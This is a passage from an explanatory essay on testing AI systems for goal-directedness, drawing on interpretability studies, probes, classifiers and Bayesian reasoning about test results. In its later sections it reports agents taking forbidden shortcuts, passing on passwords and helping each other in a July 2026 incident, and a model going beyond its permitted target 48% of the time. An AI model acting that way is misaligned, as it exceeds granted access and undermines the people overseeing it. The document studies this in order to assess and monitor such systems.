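1. It marks likely first moves next to the boxes and the agent, and likely last moves next to the targets.
2. Its weights extend each path a little at a time, preferring to continue in a straight line. These weights encode where each move leads, so they form part of a world model.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can emerge.
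4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon won, but when they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active. The result of this intervention is evidence that the network compares plans before acting. They found the same mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

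The paper notes that no examples of mesa-optimisers existed when Hubinger and colleagues coined the term, and it presents this network as a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent. That description seems mostly right. The network searches through routes, and the values in its path channels resemble scores, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

But those scores don't reflect the network's preference for short routes. It learned this preference in training, where the agent lost 0.1 of reward for every step, yet the values along a path don't fall as the path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. So even a network that searches can pursue part of its goal without representing that part as an objective.

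The experiments also show why a high success rate isn't always strong evidence of planning. Editing the channels that feed most directly into the next move produced the intended move in 99.7% of attempts, compared with 86.3% for the channels that hold the boxes' paths. But editing the first set is almost the same as choosing the move for the agent, so the lower rate is stronger evidence of planning.

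All these edits changed the agent's moves or route, but not its goal. A tester could instead edit the few channels that mainly record where the targets are, so that they show a target on an empty square. If the agent then pushed a box there, going round walls on the way, the tester would have redirected the planner by editing its goal.

The planner can handle some unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues found that it formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, but only after making the weights that extend its paths 1.4 times as large. The network is still a narrow optimiser even though it plans, because all of these levels are Sokoban and, like a chess engine, it represents nothing outside its game.

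Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of *Pac-Man*. This suggests that the design can learn to plan in more than one game, but not that a network trained on one game could plan in another.

### Earlier work on chess and mazes

Researchers had found partial evidence of this in other games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, used probes and interventions to show that a chess network takes account of later moves when choosing the next one. Bush and colleagues point out that the paper didn't investigate a wider ability to plan.

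In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified channels that tracked the cheese's location and could partly control where the network went by changing the values in those channels. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to editing a represented goal. This evidence, too, comes from one kind of environment, since both the old goal and the new ones were places in a maze.

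### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could write a line of verse without first deciding how the line will end. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by giving it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit".

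To trace how the model chose this ending, researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation. This network used 30 million features, components that often respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the ending to suit "habit".

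They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In the rabbit couplet, changing the features at any other token had no effect.

The lines the model wrote after these edits usually made sense but often didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model with "green" added wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The edit had replaced the word the model was working toward, and the model fitted its sentence to the new word even though this broke the rhyme. As in the Sokoban experiments, the researchers had changed a means and not the overall goal.

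Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a stricter standard for this kind of planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early and later produce it. That alone doesn't meet the standard, because the model would probably write "is" next even if it didn't know the capital.

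One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to produce "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always produced "a". The largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong greatly improved its choice, while strengthening random features didn't help. These interventions are evidence that the models plan, though only a word or two ahead.

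The evidence from couplets was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply it again, with the features still altered. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line it had written under the alteration than after its original line. The alteration had changed the last word but had done little to make the earlier words in the line lead up to it.

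This doesn't contradict the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model. But the 70% figure for Haiku measures only how lines ended, and the evidence that it prepares for its endings comes from selected examples. Hanna and Ameisen's test is a better template for measuring how often a model prepares for its endings.

They also conclude that the Qwen models use different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" than for writing couplets, and probably learn to plan separately for each task. A plan for the end of a line stops mattering once the line is finished. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model carries a goal through hundreds of actions in an unfamiliar environment.

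### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used couplets to compare the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the last word of the second line much better than probes at later positions did. That word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

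The researchers then copied in activations at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme, one layer at a time. With the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of its completions. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, but they did when the researchers copied activations at the last word of the first line. These two models therefore seem to get the rhyme from that word instead of using the information at the line break.

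A tester who relied on the probes would have concluded that all three models planned from the line break, and been wrong about two of them. Even for Gemma, the test measured only the rhyme. It didn't check whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen's standard requires.

Probes can also mix useful information with signals that merely accompany it. In Sokoban, edits based on earlier probes for the agent's movement produced the intended move in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified directly. The map that probes recovered from GPT-OSS-20B in the grid experiments may also contain such signals.

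### A classifier for goal-directedness

These methods require a tester to know what to look for. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* instead tries to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. Xu and Rivera start from the idea that a system has to look further ahead when only a few situations bring reward (sparse reward) than when almost every step does (dense reward).

Their measure compares two sources of policies, one of which should produce more goal-directed policies than the other. The first source might be training on sparse rewards, and the second training on dense rewards or choosing actions at random. A policy's goal-directedness, G, is the number of times more likely it is to come from the first source than from the second. If both sources supply equally many policies, and a classifier gives probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed source,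 then:

G = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 is therefore four times as likely to come from the more goal-directed source.

In their simplest experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with 10 states and four possible actions. Half of the policies were optimal for some reward function, and half were random. The classifier's inputs were features of each policy, not activations. The most useful feature was how often the policy stayed in the same state, which the reward-seeking policies did less. This fits Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open, but it also means that an agent whose goal was to stay where it was would probably get a low score.

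For the experiment with activations, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. The training signal came from one random token in each sequence for some copies, as a counterpart to sparse reward, and from every token for others. The classifier learned to tell these copies apart by their activations. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, it correctly placed those trained on ten tokens between those trained on one and those trained on all.

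This shows that the two kinds of training leave a recognisable trace that carries over to similar problems, but not that the trace is goal-directedness. Predicting one random token requires no more foresight than predicting all of them, and a copy that learned from fewer tokens may have changed less. The evidence is also correlational. Researchers could test for causation by strengthening the pattern the classifier detects and checking whether the model then pursues outcomes more persistently.

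Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general objection. A probe like this learns from examples that somebody has chosen as goal-directed, so it inherits whatever idea of a goal those examples contain. Without an exact definition of a goal, nobody can check how well the probe generalises to other cases. Different systems may also pursue the same goal by quite different algorithms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another.

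Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both simple and more complex probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network.

That conclusion seems too strong. The networks only sorted points into classes, so they had no goal in the sense of an outcome to bring about. Separately trained networks can also do the same calculation with different weights, so their raw weights are hard to compare. The Sokoban researchers, however, found the same planning mechanism in five separately trained networks. The objection is more convincing against a universal detector of goals than against a search for one candidate goal in one system.

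### When the search finds nothing

A tester can easily miss a mechanism by looking for it one component at a time. Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the three most likely heads together had almost none. But replacing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of completions.

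The tools also miss things. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their second network had failed to capture the plan. They estimate their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The tester may also be looking for the wrong description of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. A probe for cheese might find nothing in a mouse that reliably reaches cheese. Testers should therefore also probe for other likely ways the system could represent the goal.

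Hidden goals are even harder to find, because they may not lead to any single word that reveals them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, and tracing back through the model to find what caused it. They note that few researchers have tried this.

One way to judge a negative result is to train several copies of the system to pursue known goals and see how often the same tools find them. Suppose a tester gives a 50% chance that the system has a certain goal, and the tools never report a goal that isn't there. If the tools find the planted goal in 30% of copies, finding nothing in the original lowers that probability only to 41%. If they find it in 95%, the probability falls to about 5%. The true probabilities may be higher, because a goal deliberately trained into a copy could be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

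## Combining the results into a judgement

After running several kinds of test, a tester has to combine the results into a verdict that other people can check. The tester should answer the questions about selection, persistence, orientation and influence separately and give the evidence for each answer, so that anyone who disagrees can say which answer they would change.

### A profile instead of a score

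A single score would hide differences that matter to a system's owner. Suppose one system keeps pursuing its goal in rearranged mazes but fails at any unfamiliar game, while another learns new games quickly but drops its goal when someone rewords its instructions. Both might score 50%, but an owner should keep the first out of unfamiliar settings and control who writes instructions for the second.

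Others who have tried to define agency reached a similar view. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that a system can have more or less of: working out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a person in between, being goal-directed, and planning for the long term. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions and considers one system more of an agent overall only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

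Many pairs of systems have no overall ranking under this rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate several systems on four dimensions of their own, including efficacy, which is how much a system can affect its environment:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
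| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On these ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more of an agent than AlphaGo, but neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the car is more of an agent than the other.

None of these lists has a separate entry for seeking influence. The car has a lot of influence on the traffic around it, but that doesn't mean it seeks more. *Agency from a causal perspective* similarly notes that satellite navigators and content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves.

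A single number would be easier to put into a regulation, but a regulator could also use the profile, for instance by requiring extra monitoring for any system that passes the tests of both orientation and influence.

### What the patterns mean

In the table below, "yes" means the system passed a test that a system without the property would probably fail. "No" means the system failed the test even though it had the abilities the test required.

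| Selection | Persistence | Orientation | Influence | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Prepared responses that fail when conditions change |
| Yes | No | No | No | Sensible choices based on a fixed picture of the world, like a satellite navigator with an old map |
| Yes | Only in its domain | No | No | A narrow optimiser, perhaps a very capable one, which needs another look if someone connects it to anything new |
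| Yes | No | Yes | No | A system that learns its way around but has no stable goal, perhaps because its instructions supply one each time |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A goal-directed agent that doesn't seek influence, or that met no influence worth having in the tests |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A goal-directed agent that may seek influence in places nobody tested |

The tester can call a system a goal-directed agent only if it shows both selection and persistence in settings outside the domain of its training task. Orientation affects how far the agent can pursue its goal, and influence affects how much access it should have.

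Some combinations of results suggest a mistake. Dung argues that a system with no goal-directedness cannot score above zero on any other dimension of agency. Likewise, a system can't seek influence for the sake of a goal if it never selects actions for their outcomes. If a tester finds "no" for selection and "yes" for influence, the system may be collecting passwords as a learned routine, or one of the tests may have gone wrong.

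### Four profiles

The next table marks each entry as "reported" if it is based on published results or a published description of the system's design, and "reasoning" if it is based on an argument.

| System | Selection | Persistence | Orientation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for noughts and crosses | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning) |
| Chess engine that searches | Yes (reported) | Only in chess (reasoning) | No (reasoning) | No (reasoning) |
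| Trained maze agent | Partly (reported) | In new mazes, sometimes towards an unintended goal (reported) | Probably not (reasoning) | Probably not (reasoning) |
| Language-model agent with tools | Mostly (reported) | In rearranged grids (reported) | In simple games, depending on its memory (reported) | Sometimes, for its current task (reported) |

An evaluator can fill in the lookup table's row without an experiment, by reading all of its responses. The chess engine's entry for selection follows from its published design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Dung agrees, but only in a minimal sense that also covers bacteria. Both describe selection, so they don't contradict the "no" entries later in the chess engine's row.

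The maze row combines agents from several studies. Brown and Young's agents chose consistently between objects, and researchers could partly redirect a network by editing its record of where the cheese was. These results support selection, but a network that simply moves towards familiar-looking things might produce them too. Agents in the keys-and-chests mazes collected more keys than they could use. This apparent hoarding isn't evidence of seeking influence, because the spare keys didn't help with anything.

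The language-model row combines even more varied systems. The selection entry comes from ten models that mostly ignored a useless shortcut, and the persistence entry from GPT-OSS-20B navigating rotated and mirrored grids. The orientation entry comes from GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The influence entry comes from the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded, though two of their ten models never took one. The row therefore summarises what such agents can be like, but doesn't judge any one of them. To judge an agent, a tester would have to put a single version of it through all four kinds of test.

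### Combining two results

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester is assessing an agent that schedules deliveries. Based on similar systems, the tester starts with a 20% probability that the agent is goal-directed and 80% that it is narrow, or odds of 1 to 4.

The agent takes two tests. In one, a step that normally speeds up deliveries stops doing so, and the agent passes if it stops taking that step. In the other, it has to work out how an unfamiliar simulated depot operates. A goal-directed agent passes each test with probability 0.8 and a narrow system with probability 0.2, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. The agent passes both. If the results are independent, the odds that it is goal-directed are:

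1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

This is a probability of 80%. But the developer may have trained the agent on exercises like these, which would explain both passes at once. Suppose one narrow system in eight has had such practice and passes each test with probability 0.9, while the others pass each with probability 0.1. The average for narrow systems is still 0.2, so either test on its own is worth as much as before. The probability that a narrow system passes both is now:

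(1/8 × 0.9²) + (7/8 × 0.1²) = 0.11

The tester had assumed 0.2², or 0.04. If practice makes no difference to a goal-directed agent, the agent still passes both with probability 0.8², or 0.64. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 0.64 / 0.11, or about 5.8. The odds become about 1.45 to 1, which is a probability of 59%.

More tests of the same kind would not help. After a third pass on a test that practice makes easier, the probability that the system is goal-directed would be 58%, slightly lower than before, because nearly all the narrow systems that pass the first two tests have practised, and these pass more reliably than goal-directed agents do. If practice did not help on the third test, and every narrow system passed it with probability 0.1, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability to 92%.

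The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes what may be a real case of this problem. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model did far better on that benchmark than its predecessors. It improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and Opus 4.8 beat it on one game with an unusual mix of rules. According to Ning, this is what we would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, but no one can tell from the benchmark what was in the training data.

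Before multiplying likelihood ratios, the tester should therefore ask what single fact could explain several of the results. Besides practice, the system might have recognised that it was being tested, or the same faulty scoring program might have judged every run. The verdict should list these possibilities with the probability the tester gave each one, because another person may reasonably choose different probabilities.

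### Two ways to be wrong

If a tester mistakes a goal-directed agent for a narrow optimiser, its owner will expect it to become harmless outside its domain. The owner may then give it access to other settings, or leave it unsupervised there, while it is still competent and pursuing a goal nobody intended.

Calling a narrow system an agent can waste money on safeguards against plans it could never make. It can also lead the owner to trust the system too much. An owner who believes a robot will adapt to a new building may run it there unsupervised, and it may drive into a glass door.

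The right threshold depends on which of the two errors is worse. Suppose failing to monitor a goal-directed delivery agent is ten times as bad as monitoring a narrow one needlessly. Monitoring is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the agent is goal-directed is above 1/11, or about 9%. Now suppose the owner wants to put the agent in charge of a new depot without supervision. If doing this with a narrow system is ten times as bad as supervising a goal-directed one unnecessarily, the owner should go ahead only when the probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 59%, the owner should monitor the agent and keep a person at the new depot.

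### Why a pass usually tells us more than a failure

In the delivery example, a failure would have counted against agency as strongly as a pass counted for it. In most demanding tests, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a goal-directed agent passes a difficult test with probability 0.3 and a narrow system with probability 0.02, and the tester initially thinks the system is 50% likely to be goal-directed. A pass raises that probability to 94%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%.

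A goal-directed agent can fail a test for many reasons unrelated to its goals. It may not have seen the change, or the tester may have left its real goal off the list. Its software may also have discarded what it had learned, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A narrow system has fewer ways to pass a good test by accident.

Other tests are less reliable. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that needed no training. It tracked the states it had visited and used visual cues to decide what to try next. It did much better on the benchmark than the leading language models of the time, though language models have since overtaken it. Testers should run simple programs like this on their own tests. If these programs often pass, a pass is weak evidence that a system is a goal-directed agent.

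A failure becomes more informative as the tester rules out other explanations. If the system clearly perceived the change, had every ability the test required and still failed in many different settings, the tester has good evidence that it wasn't pursuing the candidate goal.

The imbalance is even greater for influence. A few clear cases of an agent taking access because it was useful show that it sometimes does so, but a hundred runs without such a case only put an upper bound on how often it does, and only for opportunities like those in the test.

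### Is any verdict objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and their conclusion would apply to these profiles too. They regard two different accounts of a system's goals as both valid if each predicts the system's behaviour well in its own context.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency as a whole. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that we can't judge any of these without making a choice that the system doesn't settle for us:

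- Boundary: someone using a stick to feel their way could include the stick or not.
- Source of action: the method of Kenton and colleagues may find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have exactly that as its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all.
- Adaptation: a fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, which one person could call adapting. It also responds to the same input in the same way every time, which another could call not adapting.

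Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame and claim that a system has or lacks agency only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

A tester can reply by fixing the frame before the tests and judging it by how well it predicts behaviour nobody has seen yet. Suppose one person says the lookup table is playing to win and another says it is following a list. Both write down the moves they expect after someone reverses the winning rule. The table then makes the moves on its list and loses. The second description predicted better, and the first person can't rescue theirs by redefining "winning" afterwards. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, though they say it is unclear which ways are defensible. Dung is more confident. He holds that a minimal kind of goal-directedness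 consists of objective patterns in behaviour, which people notice by treating a system as an agent but which exist whether or not anyone does.

This reply seems good enough for deciding what to do with a system, but it gives up the idea of a verdict that holds in every frame. Physicists can convert a car's speed from one frame to another, but nobody knows how to do that for agency. Two testers can reach opposite verdicts and both be right if one counts the training process as part of the system and the other doesn't. If two frames predict equally well in every case anyone has checked, testers can't use the results to choose between them. People also choose which behaviour is worth predicting, and a frame that predicts a robot's route perfectly may be useless for predicting what it does with a password.

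Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents than measure goals. They acknowledge that simulations based on how people use AI agents today may not match later use. Simulation is compatible with measuring goals, since it provides new behaviour on which to check a frame's predictions.

### When a verdict expires

Verdicts go out of date for the same reason, so each one should state the changes that would end it.

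**New training.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is OpenAI's own test of one kind of situation, so it doesn't settle how either model behaves elsewhere. But Sol's result clearly didn't carry over to Astra, and the next model could do worse, so the tester should repeat all four kinds of test after new training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that a provider's model can also change over time, so it is worth repeating a small, fixed set of runs regularly, even when nobody has announced a new version.

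**New tools or memory.** The tester should repeat the orientation tests after any change to what an agent can remember, because Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its memory. The influence tests also need to cover whatever new tools can reach. If an agent had no access to email during testing, its clean record is no evidence of what it would do with someone else's inbox.

Most published tests are short, and the workplace tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included no long-running memory. Rare behaviour matters more over a long job. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut in each hour, it has a 33% chance of taking at least one in a 40-hour job. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that remembers earlier obstacles may become more likely to look for a way round them. Persistence also needs retesting on longer tasks, since an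 agent that keeps to its goal for ten minutes may have lost track of it by the second day.

**Many copies working together.** Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual causal models describe a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. But copies that exchange messages can respond to one another by dividing up a task, passing on a password that only one of them found, or taking risks to help each other, as some agents did in the July 2026 incident. The tester should run the copies together, in the numbers and with the communication channels they will have in deployment, and draw up a new profile that treats the whole group as the system.
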